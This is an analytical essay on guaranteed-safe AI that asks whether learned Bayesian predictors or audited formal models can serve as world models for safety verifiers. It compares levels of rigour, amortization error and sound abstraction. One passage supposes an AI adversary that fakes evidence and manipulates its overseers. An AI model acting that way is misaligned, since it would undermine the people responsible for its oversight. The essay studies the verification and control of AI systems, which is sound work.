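# Can a learned Bayesian predictor serve as the world model in guaranteed-safe AI?

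## Background: world models, verifiers and learned posteriors

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only after a checking procedure has used a mathematical description of the world to show that the action is acceptably safe. Suppose a household robot proposes to carry a pan of boiling water across a kitchen where a child is playing. The checker must calculate an upper limit on the chance that someone gets hurt, and it lets the robot proceed only if that limit is below, say, one in 100,000. Suppose also that the only description of the kitchen, the robot and the child is a neural network that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. The network puts the chance of injury at 0.000004, which is below the threshold, but this estimate is not obviously an upper limit on the true chance. Some researchers think a network trained to approximate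 an ideal standard of probabilistic reasoning closely enough can serve as the world description. Others want equations or code that people can read and proof tools can process.

### The three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their Definition 3.1 requires a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. The *verifier* is a procedure that computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model. In the kitchen example, the world model covers how pans tip and where children run, the specification is the limit of one in a hundred thousand, and the verifier is the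 checker.

The definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation, or something comparable. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where feasible. The definition doesn't restrict how the AI system itself works, so the system can be as opaque as any current neural network, provided the verifier and the world model together establish that its behaviour or output meets the specification.

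Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. This is enough for some properties. For example, proving that a medical program never prints a dose above 50 milligrams requires no knowledge of medicine. But checking that the patient does not come to harm takes a model of the human body, because harm depends on what happens after the program prints the dose.

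Every guarantee is conditional on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for uncertainty about the model: if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, it is only about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

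### The formal definition

An appendix to the same paper states the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and 𝒫(X) for the subsets of X. Then:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a distribution over the next action. Π is the set of all policies.
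- A world model is a function m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. M is the set of all world models.
- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], which gives each pairing of a policy with a world model a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]), which computes or estimates that score and returns a set of values.

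A guaranteed-safe system combines all four components, and its verifier's output V(π, m) must fall in some permissible set. If ψ is the probability that nobody gets hurt in a day, the permissible outputs might be those that lie entirely between 0.99999 and 1.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty does not come with odds. Nobody can honestly state the probability that the child will dart to the left. The model can instead list several ways the child might behave, each with its own probabilities, and leave the verifier to pass the robot only if the specification holds under all of them. The verifier returns a set for a more practical reason, which is that it may know the score only to within an interval. The definition also admits verifiers that never finish and keep issuing better estimates. (The condition printed for these has the sets growing over time,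 which looks like a slip, since a better estimate should narrow them.)

The formal definition specifies the *type* of a world model, meaning its inputs and outputs, but not its form. A table of numbers, a physics simulator, a page of equations and a network with a trillion weights can each be a function from S × A to 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). The appendix also doesn't require a verifier to produce a *sound bound*, which is an upper bound that never falls below the true value in the model it comes from. The words "computes or estimates" allow verifiers that offer less than this. Dalrymple and colleagues express views about form through levels of rigour and the remark that a world model should ideally be interpretable, but these views aren't part of the formal definition. A learned network therefore meets the definition, and the dispute is about what a verifier could do with one.

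### Theories, posteriors and predictions

The learned alternative starts from Bayesian statistics. A *theory*, written τ, is one hypothesis about how the world works, precise enough to assign probabilities to observations. Its *prior* P(τ) is its probability before any data. Its *likelihood* P(D | τ) is the probability it gives to the data D that actually turned up. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the theory once the data are in:

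P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every theory τ′ under consideration. To answer a question, one averages the theories' answers, weighting each by its posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive*, here for an outcome y in a situation x:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, τ) · P(τ | D)

The formula assumes that, once the theory is known, the old data provide no further information about the new case.

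Suppose the predictor averages over two theories about the kitchen floor. If the floor is sound, the robot slips on one crossing in a thousand; if it is slick, the robot slips on one in five. The prior gives the sound floor 90 per cent. The robot then crosses ten times without slipping, which is nearly certain on a sound floor and has a probability of about 11 per cent on a slick one. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a slick floor from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The posterior predictive chance of a slip on the next crossing is about 0.34 per cent, and some 70 per cent of that comes from the slick-floor theory, even though it is almost certainly false. The theories that matter most to a safety question can often be ones with little posterior weight.

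In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) fit these quantities into the three-part scheme. The posterior over theories acts as the world model. The specification is a yes-or-no variable H, equal to 1 when harm occurs, whose probability depends on the theory. The verifier estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true, unknown theory and rejects the action if the bound is too high. Bengio and colleagues picture a committee of wise humans whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts works like a vote, so the member who is right may be outvoted. Taking the most alarming forecast is safe by construction, but it counts a far-fetched theory as much as a good one, so they correct for each theory's plausibility. In the kitchen floor example, the average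 is 0.34 per cent and the most alarming forecast is 20 per cent.

Both procedures assume that at least one theory under consideration describes the world correctly. Statisticians call the failure of this assumption *misspecification*. When it occurs, more data will concentrate the posterior on the least bad of the wrong theories.

### Why exact inference fails, and what amortization does

The denominator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for two theories but infeasible for a realistic family of them. This is true even if every theory is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) puts the number of such graphs at about 10¹⁸ for ten variables and 10⁷² for twenty. One more variable raises it to about 10⁸⁰, which *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018) compares to the number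 of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need decades for the ten-variable case.

Computing a probability within a single theory also requires a sum over possibilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with wet grass. Inferring "the grass is wet" from "it is raining" is easy, but the reverse inference requires weighing every other kind of weather that might have wetted the grass, and everything the question leaves out, such as whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. Deleu notes that computing such conditional probabilities is NP-hard in general, even for a single known graph, so no known method stays fast on all large cases.

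The traditional workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of theories by small random changes and records the theories it visits. It can take very long to get from one cluster of good theories to another, and it has to start again for each new dataset. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) describes how most of the computation goes into training a network on simulated data, after which the network can handle new data with little further computation.

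Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the recipe for one prominent kind, the prior-data fitted network. Draw a theory from the prior. Use it to generate an artificial dataset. Hide one outcome y, show the network the remaining data D and the situation x, and have it output a distribution q(y | x, D). Then adjust the weights to reduce the loss

−log q(y | x, D)

and repeat with a fresh theory, a great many times. Nobody computes a posterior at any stage, so it may seem odd that one comes out. The kitchen shows why. Simulate a million floors, nine in ten of them sound, and keep the runs in which the robot made ten safe crossings. About 1.2 per cent of the floors that remain are slick, and the eleventh crossing ends in a slip about 0.34 per cent of the time. A network that sees only the ten crossings cannot tell which kind of floor it is dealing with, and the output that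 minimizes its average loss is 0.34 per cent, the posterior predictive. In general the expected loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the exact posterior predictive and the network's output.

That remaining divergence is the approximation error. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) call it amortization error in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* and separate it from two other sources of error in a deployed network. "Context error" comes from limited data, and even an exact Bayesian has it. "Prior error", which includes misspecification, arises when real tasks differ from those that the prior generates. More training reduces only the amortization error. This error is awkward for a verifier because it is an average over datasets drawn from the prior, so a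 network can do very well on it and still be far off on a kind of dataset that training seldom produced.

### Networks that return averages and networks that return theories

A prior-data fitted network is a *learned Bayesian predictor*. It outputs the averaged answer directly, without producing a theory. Müller and colleagues list among the drawbacks of such networks that they "hide the latent from the user", where the latent is the unobserved theory behind the data.

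A *neural sampler* uses amortization to produce the theories themselves. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained one for causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. It starts from a graph without arrows and adds them one at a time until it selects a stop action. A filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. Training pushes the probability of ending at a given graph towards being proportional to the graph's prior times its likelihood. That product is the numerator of Bayes' rule, so training doesn't require computing the intractable denominator.

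A sampler gives a verifier more information than a predictor does. A thousand draws from an ideal sampler for the kitchen floor would include about a dozen slick floors. A verifier could calculate the chance of a slip under each sampled theory and act on the highest. The predictor returns only 0.34 per cent, and it would return the same number if the only theory were that the robot slips about once in three hundred crossings. Averaging the sampler's draws roughly gives the predictor's answer, but a verifier cannot recover the theories from that average. Sampling can still miss unlikely theories, since one with a posterior of one in a million will usually not appear in a thousand draws.

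A predictor that accepts questions about hypotheses narrows the gap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formulation of the Scientist AI proposal, in which a network estimates the probability that any given statement is true, such as "the floor is slick". An engineer could then ask how likely the floor is to be slick, and how likely a slip is if it is. But the separate answers need not fit together into one distribution, and Bengio and colleagues describe a network's direct, unreasoned outputs as potentially incoherent.

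### Two ways to write a theory down

People who want a world model they can read usually have one of two notations in mind. A *structural causal model* gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, noise εᵢ)

A structural causal model is especially useful for working out the effects of interventions. To model forcing a variable to a value, one replaces the variable's equation with that value and recomputes everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged. Deleu illustrates this with a barometer. A high reading is evidence of good weather, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the weather. A robot's action is an intervention, so judging its safety requires predicting the intervention's effects, and correlations in passively collected data may give the wrong answer. A learned predictor can be trained on data from causal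 models without containing one that anybody can read. As Müller and colleagues explain, TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data, was trained on artificial datasets that its developers generated with randomly drawn structural causal models, but its output is still a prediction.

A *probabilistic program* is computer code that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) treats a model as a simulator with randomness in it, and describes languages that add two instructions to ordinary code. "Sample" draws a random value, and "observe" conditions on something known. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) has a four-line example that tosses two fair coins, observes that at least one came up heads, and returns both results. The observation rules out one of four equally likely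 outcomes, so the chance that the first coin shows heads rises from a half to two thirds. A structural causal model can be written as a probabilistic program with one line of code for each equation, but probabilistic programs can also include loops that run a random number of times.

The figure of two thirds does not appear in the code and has to be computed. For a large program, that computation involves the same intractable sums as before, so a world model can be perfectly legible and still leave the verifier with a hard inference problem. The meaning of the code is not always settled either. Gen, Pyro and Stan, three widely used languages, handle observations by multiplying in probability densities, and *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) shows that this can yield ill-defined programs and results that disagree with statistical theory.

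## The 2024 levels of world-model rigour and three meanings of "explicit"

The formal definition leaves the form of a world model open, but elsewhere in the same paper Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building one on a rough scale from Level 0 to Level 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. That condition matters, because a Level 4 model that nobody can build provides no safety. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Nora Ammann describes the scale as a trade-off between rigour and tractability.

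### Six levels for world models

At Level 0 there is no world model, and the system's assumptions about the world are implicit in its training data and implementation. A kitchen robot trained purely by trial and error, with rewards for delivered pans and penalties for spills, would be at this level. Ammann says that such a system has a world model "somewhere", but nobody knows what it is, so nobody can predict how the robot will behave in an unfamiliar kitchen.

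Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. For example, engineers might train a network on thousands of hours of kitchen video to predict the next few seconds from the current frame and the robot's planned movement. A verifier can query this network, but nobody can inspect it to find out what it has learned about pans. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) still lists auditing implicit world models as an open challenge. According to a University of York overview, safety-critical use requires stated assumptions, causal reasoning and known operating limits, among other things, in addition to good prediction.

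Level 2 is a learned generative model whose outputs are themselves probabilistic causal models. One example is the neural sampler that Deleu and colleagues trained to draw causal graphs. Users can test a Level 2 model by checking whether it assigns enough probability to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.

Level 3 also uses probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with the help of machine learning, but human experts have fully audited them. For the kitchen, this might be a set of equations for slipping, tipping and scalding that a roboticist and a burns specialist had checked line by line.

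Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Someone would have to show that the equation for a tipping pan follows, within stated limits, from the mechanics of metal and water. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics is unfinished, but argue that the gaps, such as quantum gravity, don't matter for present AI systems and that the specification can require the system to stay where the known theories hold. They call the approach very ambitious and name the amount of computation it requires as one of its main challenges. Building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms, might reduce that computation.

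Level 5 uses no world model, only specifications that hold in every possible world. One example is that the medical program never prints a dose above 50 milligrams. Even this assumes that the physical computer runs the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

Some of the paper's own placements fit this scale badly. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, including epidemic simulators, at "Level 4 or 5". But an epidemic simulator can't be Level 5, because it is a world model, or Level 4, because nobody has derived one from fundamental physics, so Level 3 looks right. They also suggest modelling sensors at Level 5, although whether a camera reports what is in front of it depends on the world. They place programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending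 on how far people audit them, so a program can move up the scale without being changed. The scale mixes what kind of object a model is with how much people have checked it.

One system can also combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues expect stronger models of engineered parts and weaker ones of people, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They therefore suggest listing the possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, as with the child who may dart either way.

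### Sound abstraction

Level 4 turns on the phrase "sound abstraction". An abstraction replaces detailed states of the world with coarser ones, such as "the robot is near the child" in place of two exact positions. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness in a footnote. Let X be the set of detailed states, and let f : X → ΔX give the distribution over the next state. The abstraction has its own states A, its own dynamics g : A → ΔA, and a relation a : X → 𝒫A that sends each detailed state to the abstract states that represent it. The abstraction is sound if

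f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g

where ⨟ means "apply the left-hand map, then the right-hand one". On the left, the real world moves one step and someone then describes the result coarsely. On the right, someone describes the starting state coarsely and the coarse model then takes a step. Soundness means that anything the left-hand route can produce is already allowed for on the right. A limit on danger proved in the coarse model then carries over to the detailed one.

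Suppose the coarse states are "near the child" and "far from the child". A robot that is just barely far has a 30 per cent chance of being near one second later, while a robot across the room has no chance. No single probability is right for both, so a coarse model that returns one distribution for "far" cannot be sound, but a model that returns a set of distributions can be sound if the set covers every chance from zero to 30 per cent. The footnote gives g only one distribution per state, so this example needs the set-valued world models in the paper's appendix.

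The footnote also leaves the order ⪯ undefined, but it gives two other names for the idea, "reverse simulation" and "oplax coalgebra morphism", which lead to an older literature. Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices*, work out a version for automata, which are machines that move between states, here with a weight such as a probability on each move. If M_A and M_B hold the weights for machines A and B, a backward simulation from A to B is a matrix X linking their states such that

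M_A · X ⊑ X · M_B

for every kind of move, where ⊑ means that no entry on the left exceeds the matching entry on the right. With two further conditions, on how the machines start and how they finish, Urabe and Hasuo prove that every sequence of moves is at most as likely in A as in B. If A is the real system and the sequences are accidents, this is a safety guarantee. The conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can search for X with standard methods. A failed search proves nothing, because A can be safe relative to B even when no such matrix exists.

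The 2024 footnote omits the conditions on starting and finishing. Without some such condition, an abstraction relation that links no detailed state to any abstract state satisfies the formula for any g, because both sides are empty. For systems that run forever, *Coalgebraic Infinite Traces and Kleisli Simulations* (2015) restores soundness by requiring the simulation to be total, so that every detailed state is fully matched to abstract states.

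A model can be fully formal and still not be a sound abstraction. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system in which a language model plays an unfamiliar computer game, writes down the rules it infers, and formalizes them in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They altered two levels of one game so that winning took at least 19 and 36 units, then set the budgets at 18 and 35. In all six runs the system produced a valid Lean proof that the level could not be won within budget. Two of the proofs, however, gave the wrong minimum, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. In one case the learned rules omitted a way of collecting fuel, and in the other the system had attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was the cause.

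If winning were the harmful event, a verifier relying on the proof of 47 would approve a budget of 40 as safe, even though the game can be won with 36. The proof contains no error, but its model leaves out moves the real game allows, which the soundness condition forbids.

Pan and colleagues use a weaker condition than soundness, which they call a sufficient cover. The model must reproduce every optimal winning sequence step by step, but may miss other moves. They checked their proofs exhaustively against the moves that the game program permits within budget, and found that five of the six impossibility proofs could be extended to the real game. For a puzzle in another game, Lean checked an unsolvability proof against all 52,500 transitions among 7,500 configurations. These checks are very strong, but they were possible because the game program was available to search, and a kitchen has no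 such program.

### Where the learned posterior sits

Dalrymple and colleagues place the learned posterior at Level 2, "or 4, if the model passes additional checks". They never name the checks, and they oddly skip Level 3.

Taken strictly, Level 2 fits a neural sampler better than a learned Bayesian predictor. The sampler generates causal models, so its users can count how often a given model appears. A prior-data fitted network is closer to Level 1 because it returns only an averaged answer, with no theory whose credence anyone could test. The Scientist AI predictor of Bengio and colleagues falls between the two. An engineer can query it for the credence of a published theory, but the answer comes from the same network that is being tested.

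Level 2's test can catch a network that has lost a theory it should have kept. The slick kitchen floor, for example, has a posterior of about 1.2 per cent, so a sampler that never draws it in a thousand tries has gone wrong. The test can also be made sharper than the paper makes it. The intractable sum in Bayes' rule is the same for every theory, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

P(τ₁ | D) / P(τ₂ | D) = P(τ₁) · P(D | τ₁) / (P(τ₂) · P(D | τ₂))

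For the slick and sound floors, the ratio is about 1 to 83, so if a network returns 1 to 1,000, we can calculate how far off it is. Measuring this error is valuable because the paper gives no threshold for "sufficient credence", and a published model may deserve very little credence if the data count against it.

But the ratios between known theories give no information about theories nobody wrote down. A sampler could get the 1 to 83 ratio exactly right while giving no weight to a loose pan handle, or while nine tenths of its draws are nonsense. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues similarly that, in driving and robotics tests, avoiding collisions in a finite benchmark does not prove that the model represents every relevant hazard. A finite list of human theories has the same limit, which is worst in situations where the literature has no model and people most need help.

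One possible additional check is internal consistency. By the law of total probability, the chance of a slip must equal the chance of each possible floor times the chance of a slip on it, summed over the floors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that the Scientist AI predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over intermediate statements, and that the two answers agree if training has succeeded. Disagreement would be clear evidence of error, but agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose the network gives the slick floor a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of the correct 1.2, and gets the chance of a slip on each floor right. The sum is then 0.12 per cent. If the direct answer is also 0.12 per cent, the network passes, even though the true posterior risk is 0.34 per cent, nearly three times as high.

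Dalrymple and colleagues mention other safeguards for learned posteriors without calling them the additional checks. The network could be encouraged to produce theories that survive translation into natural language and back with little loss, which would help people audit them. Its error could also be estimated by sampling while it runs. Elsewhere, they recommend monitoring any deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. These safeguards would make a learned posterior safer, but none of them is the proof of sound abstraction that defines Level 4.

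The most direct route to Level 4 would be to draw a theory from a neural sampler and prove that this theory is a sound abstraction of physics. The proof would cover only the theory, so the network would have served as a source of suggestions. If a predictor returns only averages, there is no theory to verify, and the property would have to be proved of the network itself. Whether that is possible depends on what verification tools can do with a large network. The phrase "additional checks" therefore covers both the case where the learned posterior remains the world model and the case where a verified theory replaces it.

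### Eleven levels for verifiers

The same paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they give.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random to get wider coverage |
| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure, guided by the system's responses (black-box fuzzing) |
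| 5 | Does the same, guided also by the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

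Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states the standard objection from safety engineering that testing alone is insufficient when the required confidence is very high, so engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues require more, writing that strong guarantees need a verifier "at Level 8, 9, or 10".

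That sentence is in tension with the paper's own Definition 3.1, which accepts an asymptotic guarantee (Level 6). A system can therefore count as guaranteed-safe AI even though its verifier is two levels below what the authors require for a strong guarantee. The text before the definition presents the asymptotic option mainly as a fallback for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour they want. The authors' differing research programmes are probably another reason for including it. Ammann describes the paper as covering a family of approaches on which its authors hold different views, and Bengio's approach would be hard to include without the asymptotic option, because it relies on a network that should converge to the posterior with more training.

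The gap between Levels 6 and 8 is large in practice. Suppose a verifier runs 300,000 independent simulated crossings of the kitchen and sees no injury. The verifier can then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of injury in the simulator is below one in 100,000, and can calculate how much another 100,000 runs without injury would lower that bound. If the only assurance is that a network approaches the exact posterior as its size and training grow, the verifier has no bound on the network's current error, even if that assurance is correct.

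The level also depends on which object counts as the world model. If it is the trained network, a verifier can read the exact probability of injury "in the model" from the network's output, 0.000004. This satisfies the wording of Level 9 but shouldn't reassure anyone. If the world model is the exact posterior, as in the scheme of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, the network is an estimator inside the verifier, and its unknown distance from the posterior counts against the verifier's level. The same network with the same output can therefore reach Level 9 or Level 6. Treating the posterior as the world model is more honest because it keeps the approximation error visible.

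Dalrymple and colleagues add that Level 9 of the verifier scale is enough for formal proofs, since people don't need to read a proof if they trust the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long. No comparable shortcut exists for the world model. Lean's checker accepted the proof of 47 even though there was a mistake in the rules the proof started from.

### Three meanings of "explicit"

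The demand for an "explicit" world model can mean that the model is a separate component, that it has formal semantics, or that people can read it. These properties often occur together in engineering examples, so they are easy to confuse.

A separate component is one that exists apart from the agent whose actions it helps to judge. Ammann stresses this meaning in the podcast, arguing that the model cannot be hidden inside the agent under examination because the specification and the verifier both depend on it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an alternative without this separation, in which researchers extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove properties of it directly. They suspect that this will often be harder, because a good policy may be more complicated than the world it operates in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a method for playing chess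 well.

Making the world model a separate component does not make it legible. The Level 1 video simulator is separate, but its contents are billions of numbers. People can watch its predictions, but that is a poor substitute for reading the model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* cites research on trust in automation indicating that plausible visualizations encourage overtrust.

A model has formal semantics when mathematical rules fix what each of its expressions denotes, so that a claim such as "the probability of injury is below one in 100,000" is definitely true or false in the model and a proof tool can work on it. A probabilistic program in a language with settled rules has formal semantics. A neural network also has them in a weak sense, because its weights and arithmetic define an exact function, but its internal quantities usually have no definite meaning. For example,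 no rule connects the value of its four-thousandth unit to the child's position.

A formal object can still be beyond anyone's understanding. A program of a million lines may have an exact meaning even if no one has read all of it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Every entry is explicit, but the only theory of the program is the table itself, so 120 successful tests provide no grounds for trusting the next answer. Worden concludes that world models must use symbolic AI or established software engineering, not neural networks. The example supports a narrower conclusion, because the lookup table is itself conventional software but lacks a compact theory from which general properties follow. Worden also goes too far in claiming that nobody can prove general properties of a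 neural network, since Dalrymple and colleagues point to a large literature of algorithms that do so for particular networks and specifications.

Third, people who ask for an explicit model may want readable text. Any parent can criticize the theory that "wet tiles make the robot slip, and children run about more before dinner", but a proof tool can't use it. The Scientist AI's explanations are of this kind, though more structured. According to Bengio and colleagues, a second learned component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, the predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system can return the statements along with its answer. A reader can notice that the statements leave out the pan handle, but can't see why the network gave the slick floor a probability of 0.1 per cent.

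Level 3 requires that experts have audited the model, so a short, readable program that nobody has read does not meet it.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims for all three properties, with a common language and platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and checking proofs. The table compares its approach with the others. It omits the sceptical view that form is not the obstacle, because that view is a claim about accuracy and doesn't propose a particular kind of model.

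| Proposal | Place on the 2024 scale | Separate from the agent | Formal semantics | Readable by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited formal model (ARIA) | 3, or 4 with proofs from physics | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Learned Bayesian predictor (Bengio and colleagues) | 2, or 4 with "additional checks"; nearer 1 if it returns only averages | Yes, when it guards another system | Only as arithmetic | The statements it considers, but not the source of their probabilities |
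| Neural sampler over causal models | 2, or 4 with "additional checks" | Yes | Each sampled model, once its equations are filled in; the sampler only as arithmetic | Each sampled model, if it is small |
| Code written by language models (Pan and colleagues) | 2, 3 or possibly 4 | Yes | Yes, if the language has settled rules | Yes, if it is short and clearly written |
| Opaque model inside a statistical guarantee | 1 | Yes | Only as arithmetic | No |
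| Readable policy with no world model (Dalrymple and colleagues) | None | No | Yes, if someone extracts it as code | Yes, if the extraction succeeds |

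## The case for a formal model that people have audited

A separate, formal and readable world model takes a lot of work, because some people have to write it and others have to check it. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme, argues that this work is unavoidable. His 2024 thesis for ARIA starts from the fact that a safety proof assumes the world model is right about what might happen. A proof checker can't detect an error in the model, so teams of people have to audit it, in a language that both they and proof tools can work with.

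### Proof against an adversary

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, had already made a more sweeping case. It assumes that an AI system, or somebody using it, may be an adversary cleverer than its overseers. Such an adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs, but it can't prove a false theorem. Proofs are also easy to check, even when they are hard to find. People could therefore accept a plan from a system they distrust if it came with a valid proof. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specification.

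Tegmark and Omohundro also want most deployed systems to be conventional code. They think neural networks succeed because they learn well. Training can use gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight, but a search through possible programs has no such guide. They argue that once training ends, a network is only one way of running an algorithm, and another AI system could rewrite that algorithm as verifiable code. ARIA's plan requires less, because only the world model must be readable and the AI system can remain a network. This is easier to defend, since Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to put all its tacit knowledge into code.

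Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every world consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument works for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description. In a physical setting such as a kitchen, the axioms leave much unspecified, so a missing proof shows only that an accident happens in *some* world consistent with them, which may not be ours. Ruling out the other worlds takes a better world model. Tegmark and Omohundro assert that physical and social systems can be modelled precisely, but they list bounding the errors of physical models as an open problem.

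### Assumptions that outsiders can dispute

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, and a regulator can reject them. Suppose the household robot looks for the child with a camera and a laser scanner, each of which misses the child on one crossing in a thousand. A fault tree, a standard engineering diagram for combining failures, gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss, provided the failures are independent. The model includes this assumption explicitly, so a regulator may ask whether steam from cooking blinds both sensors. If they always fail together, the true figure is one in a thousand.

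A network that returned one in a million might have made the same mistake, but the regulator would have no line to strike out. The regulator could still query it about steamy kitchens, and might get a good answer, but would have to think of steam without any text to prompt the idea. The formal model's advantage depends on how often reviewers spot such lines, which is an empirical question.

Rival governments also need to be able to read the model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates to the inspections behind nuclear treaties, which let countries verify each other's conduct without much trust. But a certificate proves only that the system is safe in the model, so a government that can't read the model learns only that its rival's system is safe under assumptions the rival chose. Two governments could instead agree on a published neural network, run it separately and get the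 same result, but if one of them doubted the result, neither could identify the assumption they disagreed about.

The kind of safety specification that Dalrymple wants gives another reason for an explicit model. His thesis offers an example that limits the chance of the AI harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For one child, it reads

P(harmed if the robot acts, and unharmed if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

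where both halves refer to the same occasion, with the same floor and the same stumble. Now suppose a predictor puts the chance of injury at 30 in 100,000 if the robot carries the pan and 25 in 100,000 if it does nothing. If every injury that happens without the robot would also happen with it, the robot adds 5 in 100,000 and passes. If the two sets of injuries never overlap, the figure is 30 in 100,000 and the robot fails. The predictor's two probabilities are compatible with both cases.

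A structural causal model gives a definite answer about the robot's effect on a crossing, because a verifier can run its equations twice with the same noise, once with the robot and once without. The answer could still be wrong, since nobody ever observes the same crossing both ways, and different equations can fit the same data. But the assumption that determines the answer is written in the equations, so a critic can find it.

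### Checked parts and unpredictable people

Formal models can also be built from parts. Dalrymple imagines separate models of an epidemic, a power grid and a vaccine programme that fit together, so that a lockdown in one changes electricity demand in another. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same for hardware and software, with chips that run only proven code and programs made of subroutines that come with their own proofs. Once a part has been checked, it can be reused, just as one model of a pan works for every kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with test suites, where developers have to repeat the work for each new AI system.

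People also need to check how the parts of the model interact. A pan model may predict spills correctly and a floor model may describe dry tiles correctly, but an accident can still happen when steam from the pan condenses on the tiles. If the floor model includes the assumption that the tiles are dry, a formal platform can flag the conflict, but only if somebody included steam in the pan model.

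People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They prefer *nondeterminism*, the technical name for listing what a person might do without giving odds. (A related device is the credal set, a set of probability distributions that nobody ranks by likelihood.)

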